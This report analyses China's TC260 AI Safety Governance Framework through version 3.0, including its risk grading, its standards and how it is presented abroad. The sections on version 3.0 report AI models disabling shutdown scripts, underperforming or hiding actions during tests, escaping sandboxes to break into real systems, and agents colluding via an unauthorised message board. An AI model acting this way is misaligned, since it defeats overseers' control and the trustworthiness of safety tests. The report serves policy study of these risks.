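| Answers homework questions in one school | None (starting point) | Low |
| Answers homework questions in every school in the country | Scale | Moderate |
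| Can also plan complex experiments by itself | Level of intelligence | Considerable |
| Helps to run laboratories that work with dangerous viruses | Application scenario | Major |

A school's AI assistant would justify closer supervision if it were used more widely, became more capable or were moved to a riskier setting. A mistake that affects a few pupils in one school would affect millions if every school used the assistant. A more capable version could help a determined student cause harm. In a virus laboratory, its mistakes could be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm.

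The framework leaves much of the detail to sector regulators. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want those regulators to adapt it. For example, a health regulator could decide what a hospital must do about a "major" risk, and a financial regulator could set different rules for banks.

This approach works best when a product has a known purpose and number of users, and an open-weight model has neither. The company might release its biology assistant for use in schools, and someone else could download it for a laboratory the company has never heard of. An unreleased model poses a similar problem because almost nobody is using it yet. If regulators averaged the three factors, a very capable but unreleased model could get a low grade. They could avoid this by deciding that no model above some level of capability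 counts as low risk, whatever its use, but they would then need a way to measure capability.

### What the framework does not require

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as a serious document. They expected China's binding rules to keep prioritizing control of politically sensitive content, but they saw the framework's attention to weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale dangers. They also concluded that the framework was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese specialists believe. In their view, Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic, though China still puts development ahead of risk in what it says and does.

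The main objection to both versions is that they set no capability thresholds, required tests or penalties. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI does set such thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its red lines is a model lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and it lists sets of test questions that developers can use to check for this.

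The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it commit to defining levels of risk by what their models can measurably do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. They also have to estimate when they might build a model that passes the highest level. The code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign have to show this another way.

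A Chinese developer could ignore everything in TC260's framework about weapons and loss of human control without breaking a rule. It could also follow the recommendation to run regular safety tests and never test for either danger.

The usual reply is that it is too early to look for requirements, because such guidance often comes before standards and binding rules, as Sheehan and Singer expected here. More than a year later, there is enough evidence to check whether those standards and rules followed.

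### Did standards follow?

TC260's draft plan of January 2025, which followed version 1.0 of the framework, covered 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI. Some of those approved or in development dealt with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 also intended to write standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and the safety of AI agents. One proposed guide would have covered how developers can build guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

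In March 2025 the industry ministry's AI standards committee published its own draft guide, which included standards on interpretability, AI agents and risk classification, to be finished within two to three years. Those deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to count them as missed.

TC260 quickly finished its standards on labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer reported that some were in effect by October 2025 and counted them as evidence that the framework leads to real standards. But labelling is one of the less contentious parts of the framework and has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

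The national standard for generative AI is weaker evidence. The market regulator (SAMR) and the standards administration (SAC) issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) in April, and it took effect that November. But its first draft dates from May 2024, four months before version 1.0. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given soon after version 1.0 came out, a speaker noted that the draft did not specify long-term risks and said it remained to be seen how the framework's ideas on frontier safety would enter the final standards. This standard includes none of those ideas and covers only current harms. A separate SAMR and SAC draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), also predates the framework. It appeared on TC260's website in April 2024.

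TC260's emergency guide came out a week after version 2.0. Concordia AI found that the guide briefly refers to AI-driven cyberattacks but otherwise contains nothing on dangerous misuse or loss of control. The guide's example of an incident at the highest level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI still thought the guide useful because it gets companies used to running drills and reporting serious incidents to regulators.

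The best test of version 2.0 is the risk-grading standard developed from it. A draft appeared on 15 July 2026, ten months after the framework. China Briefing, a business information site, reported that the public could comment until 13 September 2027, and called the 14-month window unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* gives the same date. 13 September 2026 would have been exactly 60 days after publication, so the year could be a mistake in the original notice. If 2027 is correct, companies will not have a final standard until late that year at the earliest.

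The draft's title refers to grading the security of AI *applications*, so the draft may have the same trouble with general-purpose models as the local regulations that grade AI by its use.

Other drafts use the idea of human control in a more everyday sense. TC260 consulted until 26 April 2026 on ethical guidelines that list "weakening of human control" among five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*. In June 2026 it published draft security guides for healthcare and education. The healthcare guide keeps physicians as the decision-makers, as LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports. This is consistent with version 2.0's principle that people should have the final say, and it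 would protect patients from doctors' overreliance on chatbots, but it has little bearing on an AI system that is trying to evade its developers' control.

National law has not supplied penalties either. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and Concordia AI found that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

The reply is right that standards follow the framework, and labelling standards followed quickly. Standards for the gravest risks have been slower, and most of that work is still in drafts and plans. Meanwhile, TC260 has kept revising the framework. Concordia AI was already analysing version 3.0 on 23 September 2026, when the grading standard was still a draft.

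## What did version 3.0 of the framework add in September 2026?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, mainly adds warnings about things AI systems do without being asked, including deceiving their testers, refusing to shut down and breaking into other computers. It also warns that AI has started to improve itself, and it calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks. AI agents and robots have their own entries. Some of the language comes from Chinese diplomacy, including a reference to WAICO, which was then two months old. The framework is still voluntary, but a Chinese legal scholar expects regulators to measure companies against it.

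### Self-improving AI and catastrophic risk

The preface describes a year in which AI moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Models got better at planning long tasks, keeping track of earlier material and reasoning through hard problems. Developers used them to build agents, AI systems that can complete a task in many steps by running programs and using other software. TC260 says AI products have spread quickly from specialists to the general public, and it sees two new dangers in this: cyberattacks are becoming more automated and larger in scale, and problems that start in computer networks can now cause damage in the physical world.

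Version 3.0 also describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will develop faster than people can predict, or in directions they can't control.

Suppose a company uses a model to write the software that trains its next model. If the new model is better at this work than the old one, the one after that could be better still and arrive sooner. People would have less and less time to test each model before it started work on its successor.

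Version 3.0 treats self-improvement as a trend that has already appeared, whereas version 2.0 said only that sudden leaps in intelligence could not be ruled out. The preface to version 3.0 gives no example or measurement of the trend. "Self-improvement" may refer to models that write much of their developers' code, which is now common, or to something closer to a model that develops its successor without help.

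Chapter 1, on principles, opens with a call for active research on "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). TC260 does not define a catastrophe there or specify who should agree on the norms. Chinese regulators and companies could settle domestic norms among themselves, perhaps through TC260, but global norms would need diplomats. The same paragraph makes innovation the "first priority", so the call for norms is not a proposal to slow AI development.

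The principle on preventing loss of control keeps its title from version 2.0. In version 3.0 it starts with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then repeats much of Xi's April 2025 formula on laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, and ends with the aim of always keeping AI under human control. TC260 put a specific danger next to the formula, which Xi's published remarks did not do.

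### Models that deceive their testers

A new entry covers models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, give itself unauthorized permissions, acquire outside resources and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. The framework now explicitly covers deception and shutdown resistance, both missing from version 1.0.

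The risk described in the new entry requires only that a model is pursuing a goal it can reach more easily by breaking the rules. Unlike the older warning about AI seizing control, the entry does not mention AI becoming self-aware.

A box beside the entry summarises three kinds of reported incident:

- After a user told a model to shut down, the model changed or disabled the script that was supposed to stop it, and carried on with its task.
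- Models that recognised a test deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used weaknesses in the test environment to get out of it, and then broke into real systems.

A model might do worse on purpose because it may face fewer limits if it appears less capable. For example, a developer who finds that a model is very good at hacking may restrict it or delay its release.

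TC260 cites industry reports for these incidents and does not name any company or model. Two weeks later, Hu Hanyan and Qin Sheng described similar cases for the Shanghai news site The Paper, in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents had gone outside the bounds of a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real outside systems.

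Hu and Qin caution against attributing all of these cases to models escaping, since some happened partly because testers had left internet access open by mistake. TC260's summary allows for this by mentioning configuration errors as well as software flaws. Closing an open connection is fairly easy compared with training a model not to look for one. Li Zhongrui, a researcher at the security firm DARKNAVY, told Hu and Qin that in some cases nobody had ordered an attack, and the models had chosen to cheat to finish a task or get a higher score.

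The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust the results of its safety tests. The last effect is awkward for China's own plans, which rely on three layers of checking. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described these layers in state television's report on the new version, carried by CNR. Companies assess their own models, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks.

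Three layers of testing protect better than one against a careless or dishonest company, but they help less if the model itself misleads the testers, because it could recognise all three tests. Regulators would learn more by also observing the model in ordinary use, where it has fewer signs that it is being tested. Li did say that testing should continue throughout the process and change with the technology, which at least makes the tests harder to anticipate.

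Some simpler tests are not in place yet either. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC technical centre that also took part in the drafting, told state television that China urgently needed routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model guardrails, but did not mention tests for deception.

### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Version 1.0 described people using AI to attack computers. In version 3.0, TC260 treats AI's impact on cybersecurity as a separate group of risks and divides it into three parts.

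First, AI makes attacks easier. People can describe an attack in ordinary language and have a model carry it out, and they could even build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Second, defences are falling behind, because many look for fixed patterns and an AI-driven attack can change its methods as it goes. TC260 adds that AI is developing unevenly, which upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

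The third danger is an attack that no person intended, in which an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its limits, decides on its own to attack and does so. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

In a hypothetical example (not TC260's), a company asks an agent to collect prices from its suppliers' websites. One supplier keeps its prices behind a login page, and the agent exploits a flaw in the page to get the full list. The agent has broken into the supplier's website even though the company's request was ordinary.

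This weakens the two remedies that version 1.0 listed for cyber weapons. The first was to trace how people use AI systems, which helps to catch a criminal, but here the trace would lead to an employee who wanted a list of prices. The second was to remove features that people might abuse. That would still work, but the agent needs internet access and the ability to run programs for its legitimate work, so removing them could make it useless.

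A second box explains how an error in a model's reasoning can turn into a real attack. Developers give agents access to networks, files and programs. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and real-time monitoring are all too weak, nothing stops an agent from acting on a bad decision. The box reports that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, got past the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

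### Open and closed models

Version 3.0 also compares the safeguards on open and closed models. With an open model, users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot update or repair every copy.

In the same entry, TC260 criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safeguards, under rules that outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. Both criticisms are fair, but the risks are different, because a safeguard may still stop a terrorist if it is opaque but not if the terrorist has removed it.

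The even-handedness suits Chinese developers, many of which release open models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they promote these models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence.

### Agents and robots

Version 3.0 added separate groups of application risks for agents and for embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. Earlier versions mostly grouped application risks by the area they affected, such as cyberspace or the real world.

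Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change on state television. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the interview, Wen calls it a "structural shift" in governance. Wen says that people in the internet age moved real-world activities and information online, whereas agents now act online and affect the real world.

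TC260 lists four kinds of agent risk. The table applies them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals the agent's login details or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much access | The agent only needs to read invoices but can also change suppliers' bank details |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its goal or drifts from it, or an attacker replaces the goal | Told to cut costs, the agent stops paying for the company's insurance |
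| Use of tools | An attacker takes over a tool that the agent uses, or feeds it false data | A compromised currency converter makes the agent overpay |
| Memory | The agent stores the wrong things, or an attacker alters or steals what it has stored | An attacker plants a false record that the company has approved a fake supplier |

Most of these are familiar security problems that now apply to agents. Companies already worry about stolen passwords and employees with too much access. Guangming Daily's *筑牢智能时代的网络安全防线* (2026) quotes Yang Xiaoning, a Huawei security executive, who wants companies to treat agents as "digital employees" and manage their identities and permissions. The entries on reasoning and memory also cover an agent that goes wrong without an attacker or a careless owner.

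The embodied AI group also has four parts. Sensors can misread their surroundings when someone interferes with them or the light suddenly changes. Faulty decisions, software or hardware can lead a machine to injure people or damage property. Robots designed to seem human can manipulate people or make them emotionally dependent, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm. When many machines work together, as in a warehouse or a drone swarm, one machine's failure can spread to the others.

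Agents also have their own risk management framework, in Appendix 2. It takes up nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading risks. TC260 had published a separate guideline on agents on 1 July. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, the guideline is meant to help people and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents in line with existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

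Li Zhongrui, one of the security specialists Hu and Qin interviewed, advises people managing agents to assume that the agents will misbehave and to concentrate on limiting the damage. People should make the final decision on risky or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or transferring money. They can't check every other step, so they should decide in advance what an agent may read, which tools it may use, what it may send out and when it must stop and hand over to a person.

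Scale is one reason for this approach. Li imagines a company with a thousand agents, each performing a hundred tasks a day. If one in 10,000 of those 100,000 daily tasks went wrong, the company would have ten incidents a day.

Agents can also make each other more dangerous. Hu and Qin cite an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 took part in the attack. Later agents reused information and methods left by earlier ones, so a company that checked its agents one by one could miss the problem.

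Version 3.0 includes loss of control in all three of the framework's risk classes, whereas version 1.0 had a single entry on it, at the end of its list. TC260 now treats a model that deceives its testers as an inherent risk and an agent that launches its own cyberattack as an application risk. The introduction to the risk chapter gives AI escaping human control as an example of a secondary risk, the class that covers effects on society.

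### Diplomatic language in a domestic text

Chinese officials have linked all three versions to the 2023 Initiative, which the framework is supposed to implement. In version 3.0 the diplomatic language also appears in the preface, the principles and the list of risks.

In the preface, TC260 says one purpose of the new version is to find the right answers to four "questions of the times" (时代之问) about AI, which Xi raised in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The preface does not explain the questions. TC260 evidently expected readers to know them, though a foreign engineer looking for advice on agents probably would not.

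The principle on international cooperation calls for China to make full use of "authoritative" and open platforms such as WAICO. It also calls for countries to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to form a global governance framework with broad consensus soon. Xi had asked for this in nearly the same words at the April 2025 Politburo session.

The list of inherent risks contains another political passage. Under supply-chain security, TC260 complains that certain countries use technological monopolies, export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back development and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, which could make chips, software, tools and services unavailable. The 2023 Initiative had already objected to technological monopolies and coercive measures in similar terms, and version 1.0 of the framework also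 listed export restrictions as a risk.

Losing access to chips is a real problem for a Chinese developer, and a company would be right to consider it when planning for risks. But the entry also assigns blame, and it comes just after entries on faulty chips and insecure software components. An official in Washington would find American trade policy listed among the things that make AI unsafe. Governments that might otherwise use the catalogue as a shared starting point would have to remove that entry or accept China's side of the dispute.

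The material TC260 borrowed from diplomacy consists mostly of institutions to support and grievances to repeat. It has little to do with the new warnings about AI behaviour. TC260 took its cases of deception and shutdown resistance from industry reports.

### A yardstick without legal force

State television's interviewer asked Wen how a document that is not a mandatory law could lead companies to act. In the full Chinese transcript, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls the framework a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can measure companies against when supervising them, and says companies should therefore meet it first. Wen adds that following it voluntarily would help them win consumers' trust. China Daily translates 标尺 as "benchmark" and reports that regulators "may follow this guideline".

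This would give the framework force sooner than waiting for the standards and binding rules that Sheehan and Singer expected to follow version 2.0. An official deciding whether to approve a chatbot could ask whether the company had followed the framework's recommendations. Model registration has already relied in a similar way on an earlier TC260 document with no legal force.

However, Wen is an academic who was describing what regulators could do, and gave no example of one that had used the framework this way. The idea also works better for some parts of the text than others. An inspector can check whether an agent has access to more files than it needs, but it would be much harder to check whether a company is paying enough "attention and vigilance" to self-improving AI.

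The interviewer also mentioned that version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models and prohibits some conduct. Wen answered in general terms that safety measures should be stricter where the risk is higher. A prohibition in a voluntary document would not be binding unless a regulator or court enforced it.

The first principle of version 3.0 recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under controlled conditions and correct errors without the usual consequences. (These differ from the technical sandboxes that testers use to isolate a model from other computers.) It also directs regulators to act promptly on risks to the public, to national security and to "human survival and development". A regulatory sandbox is less suitable for a model that could copy itself out of the trial than for a medical chatbot that gives poor advice to a few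 volunteers, because nobody could correct the error once the model had copied itself elsewhere.

### Who is the warning for?

In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) observes that version 3.0 also came out in English and was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". The English edition is weak evidence for this, because TC260 published version 1.0 in English too. Much of the new material, such as the advice on poisoned tools and corrupted memory, is also practical guidance that a Chinese company running agents could use but that would do little to impress a foreign government. The references to WAICO and export controls fit Thorbecke's description better.

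Thorbecke still sees the document as a sign that Chinese policymakers are paying attention to these dangers. Beijing had dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. That same month, a committee under China's internet regulator warned that AI might develop beyond human control.

Wen's interview shows how China can take the danger seriously without accepting that anyone should slow down. Asked about American executives who wanted to slow AI development and described China's progress as a threat to US security, Wen called this argument one-sided and said that China's yardstick for safety applied to the whole world. China Daily's English excerpts leave that exchange out.

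Some people in the Chinese industry doubt that they face this danger yet. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Xu suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If regulators agreed, they could read the box on deceptive models as a description of other countries' problems.

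There is already evidence against that reading. According to the American company Frontier Security, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in self-improving AI than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

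## How is the framework presented to foreign audiences, and who uses it?

Chinese officials present the framework abroad as a public good that China has made for everyone to use. TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese, and each version comes with the claim that it carries out the 2023 Initiative. According to news reports, officials speaking to foreign governments talk mostly about openness and cooperation and say little about weapons or loss of control. Chinese expert bodies are much more specific about these dangers, but they don't speak for the government. Foreign specialists cite the framework, and a few have praised it. None of the Chinese, European or American accounts of its reception discussed below reports that another state has adopted it.

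### The English text and the link to the 2023 Initiative

TC260 put the Chinese and English texts of version 3.0 in a single file, with the Chinese on pages 1 to 48 and the English on pages 49 to 130. The CAC had also attached English texts to its announcements of the first two versions, according to Geopolitechs.

An official translation doesn't settle every question for foreign readers. The English contents page of version 3.0 lists a chapter on "secondary" risks and another on safeguards against "derivative" risks. Both words translate 衍生, so a reader might wrongly think there is a fourth class of risk.

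TC260 had foreign readers in mind from the start. In the introduction to version 1.0, the committee says it wanted to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies, researchers, civil organisations and individuals. SESEC shared the English text with European readers, with a disclaimer that TC260 had supplied the translation.

The release notice for version 3.0, which Xinhua published, repeats that the earlier versions implement the 2023 Initiative. This makes a technical guide look like a step China took to carry out its own proposal to the world. The claim is loose, because the Initiative's proposals are broad enough to cover almost any Chinese document on AI safety.

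TC260 has launched every version during China's cybersecurity week in September, an event meant to raise awareness among the Chinese public. The announcements also carry a diplomatic message. In 2025, an official of CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre that organised the drafting of version 2.0, hoped the framework would help build a model of governance that "transcends borders, sectors, and industries" (Geopolitechs' translation) and support cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. Version 2.0 recommends working on global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS.

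English-language state media sometimes give the framework a higher status than the Chinese announcements do. The CAC called version 2.0 a technical document of the standards committee, but Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, told English readers of Science and Technology Daily that "the Chinese government" had drafted it. China Daily also said the Chinese government had issued version 3.0. This isn't simply wrong, because the CAC does guide the work, but foreign readers could mistake voluntary guidance for government policy. China Daily did print excerpts from state television's interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, which explained that the framework is not mandatory.

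English-language coverage of the gravest risks has also varied. China Daily's 2024 report on version 1.0 mentioned risks to data, systems and applications, in areas such as networks and ethics. It left out weapons and AI escaping human control, and quoted a cybersecurity executive on how AI can improve network defences. Lin's article on version 2.0 referred to "potential weaponization" and to uncontrollable risks to human survival. A month later, Jiang quoted the framework's warnings on both subjects at length. State media were therefore willing to tell foreigners about these dangers, at least after version 2.0 gave them more emphasis.

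### A "China solution" that matches other countries' rules

Jiang's article also calls the framework a "China solution" to global AI governance. The phrase comes from Hong Yanqing, the Beijing Institute of Technology professor who commented on version 2.0, not from an official. But it fits the Party's guide to the Third Plenum, which called for China to keep supplying "Chinese solutions" to the world.

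Hong argues that the framework also brings China closer to international norms. The main example is the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, which Hong compares to American and European approaches to synthetic media. Hong also mentions the framework's advice to use deepfake detectors when governments publish information or courts examine evidence, and its support for widely shared ideas such as "trustworthy AI".

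Labelling is a good example of common ground because governments with very different political systems want people to know when a video is fake. But two countries could have identical labelling rules and still disagree about whether a developer should release a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Hong's examples don't show that China and other countries agree on whether to release such models.

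Wen made a more modest case in the television interview, saying that major countries need to build trust and should learn from each other's governance practices. On this view, the framework could be useful abroad without becoming a global standard, because a foreign regulator could borrow one good idea from it and ignore the rest.

### What officials have said in person

The clearest case of an official presenting the framework to foreign governments came on 17 September 2026, three days after the release of version 3.0. Wang Jingtao presented it to AI officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Nanning, southern China. Wang chairs TC260, the committee that produced the framework.

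According to 中国侨网's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026), Wang listed the framework among the "public goods" (公共产品) that China had released, together with its guidelines on AI ethics. Wang then made four proposals:

- encourage open-source AI and use it to support industry
- make AI inclusive and narrow the digital divide
- keep AI safe and controllable
- strengthen multilateral cooperation and build a fair system of governance

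Only the third proposal touches on frontier risk, and it does so in general terms. The report does not record Wang mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their testers, although the meeting's theme was AI governance and a safe future. Wang may have said more, since a short news report can leave out much of a speech, but the summary suggests what the organisers thought worth publicising.

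In reply, a minister from Singapore wanted regulators to share more experience and pointed to a new dialogue with China on digital policy. The head of Thailand's Big Data Institute described the country's language-model project and its centre for AI governance, and hoped for cooperation on skills and data markets. Neither is reported to have mentioned the framework.

The meeting also released an initiative on AI ethics and safety cooperation. 第一财经's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026) reports that officials from 11 ASEAN countries attended, and describes the initiative as "aimed at" ASEAN (面向东盟). Neither outlet gives the initiative's terms or reports that any ASEAN government signed it.

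Six days after the Nanning meeting, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, addressed the Security Council on AI and international security. Xinhua's report doesn't mention the framework, but the speech shares some of its vocabulary. Fu urged countries to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's inherent (内生) and secondary (衍生) risks, which are two of the framework's three classes. In the same sentence, he called for action against terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs who misuse AI, which would fall under the framework's other class, application risks.

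Of the eight elements, Fu mentioned emergency response specifically. Fu covered weapons misuse only in general terms, by referring to terrorists misusing AI, which could also mean propaganda or fraud. Fu also wanted people always to keep the final decision, but said so in a passage on military AI. A commander who approves every strike would meet that demand, but this would not stop a civilian model from copying itself out of its developer's computers. On open models, Fu encouraged more sharing and is not reported to have warned about misuse.

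China also stressed openness when it hosted the World Internet Conference's annual summit in Wuzhen that November. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) reports about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions, and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries at a separate meeting. Premier Li Qiang promised to promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Li also offered to work with other countries on security challenges and opposed a "digital iron curtain".

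Some of the Chinese experts at Wuzhen talked about safety. 科技日报 reported that Hu Naying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), described a system of risk grading, controls throughout a product's life and supporting technical standards. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute thought a prominent problem was whether AI-generated content was accurate and fitted human values. Version 3.0 of the framework, released seven weeks earlier, covers less familiar worries, including deceptive models and cyberattacks that no one ordered.

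Hu suggested that countries use standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical rules, and meetings like the one in Wuzhen to reach agreement. Parts of the framework could become international standards if the ITU adopted them. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, was in Wuzhen and called for more coordination of standards. The newspaper doesn't report that China had proposed any part of the framework to the ITU.

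### Who else speaks for Chinese AI safety?

Foreigners who want details can get them from several Chinese bodies that are close to the government without being part of it.

The **China AI Safety and Development Association** has the most diplomatic role of these. Its Chinese name uses the term "research network", which better describes a group of institutions that includes state ones such as CAICT. In July 2025 it hosted the session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. A deputy mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under the state planning agency gave opening speeches. The guests included four winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson.

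The session produced an updated version of Chinese companies' safety commitments. IT之家 reports that CAICT planned to follow up by having companies disclose their practices and by testing those practices. The commitments are more specific about developers' duties than most diplomatic texts, but their language on weapons, which refers to misuse in "frontier fields", is vaguer than TC260's. The association's ability to bring parties together seems to matter more than its publications.

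When version 2.0 of the framework came out, Geopolitechs predicted that WAICO would replace the association as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad, while the CAC focused on domestic rules.

The World Internet Conference began as a yearly event and became an international organisation based in Beijing in July 2022. Its founders, according to China Daily, were the mobile industry's global association (GSMA), Alibaba, Tencent, a Chinese laboratory, the body that runs China's internet domain names, and CNCERT. CNCERT also organised the drafting of version 2.0 of the framework. This overlap makes the conference at least semi-official, even though foreigners take part in its work.

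Its safety programme is led by Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The programme has published two reports. The first, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, proposes a global system centred on the UN. It looks for models in other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical help, and the World Health Organization, which has binding rules on reporting epidemics. A similar body for AI could check whether countries were keeping their promises and require them to report serious incidents.

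The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that process it, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI model onto a few hard drives. Still, the comparison gives governments actual institutions to argue about, which makes it more concrete than a general call for cooperation.

Zeng and colleagues also present the framework in a survey of national efforts, where they place it between the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan. They describe the three together as offering guidelines for trustworthy AI that address "the risks of technological loss of control". Most of the detail on loss of control comes from the framework, but a foreign reader could easily conclude from this description that all three texts cover it equally well.

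The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, came out in November 2026. Its contributors include Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk. The writing group, which is almost entirely Chinese, says the conclusions "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country."

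The **Frontier AI Risk Management Framework**, with its red and yellow lines, was developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent. Version 2.0 came out in July 2026. Concordia AI then worked with the Chinese developer Z.AI on a companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It applies the same method to open-weight models, which developers can no longer control after release.

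For each element, the table compares TC260's framework, the most detailed official text, with the most specific statement in these expert bodies' work.

| Element | TC260's framework | Expert bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Warns that AI may escape human control | World Internet Conference: there is no scientific guarantee that superintelligent AI would stay controllable |
| Weapons misuse | Keep data on weapons out of training | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: red and yellow lines for biological threats |
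| AI-driven cyberattack | Describes attacks that people order and attacks that agents start themselves | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: red and yellow lines for cyberattack |
| Deception or shutdown resistance | Summarises incidents without naming companies | World Internet Conference: cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Open-weight misuse | Notes that users can remove safeguards | Tse and colleagues: four factors for judging the danger of a release |
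| Risk grading | Five levels, based on use, intelligence and scale | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: lines that trigger stronger safeguards |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | Repeats Xi's formula and adds general measures | World Internet Conference: compares the readiness of 24 countries |
| Developer duties | Regular safety tests | World Internet Conference: tests for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds set in advance |

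### Superintelligence and the case for caution

The biggest difference is over what to do about loss of control. TC260 calls for research on norms for catastrophic risks without defining a catastrophe. The World Internet Conference's second report defines one as a widespread harm that is hard to reverse and may threaten humanity's long-term survival. The main causes it lists are loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

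The report also recommends caution with research, development and use that could lead to superintelligence "until adequate safety and controllability have been established". Superintelligence here means AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important fields. The recommendation would be hard to reconcile with TC260's principle that innovation is the "first priority". A developer following TC260 could continue while experts worked out the norms, whereas one following the World Internet Conference would have to slow down if nobody could yet show that the system was controllable.

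The paper treats fraud and other crime, false information, and failures in critical services as more urgent than superintelligence, because they already do a lot of harm. Catastrophic risks have appeared only to a limited extent in the real world, and the evidence for them comes mainly from tests and expert judgement. But the paper recommends acting before deployment wherever a harm could be widespread and irreversible. That could mean restricting a model or postponing its release, and keeping ways to take over from it, return to an earlier version or switch it off.

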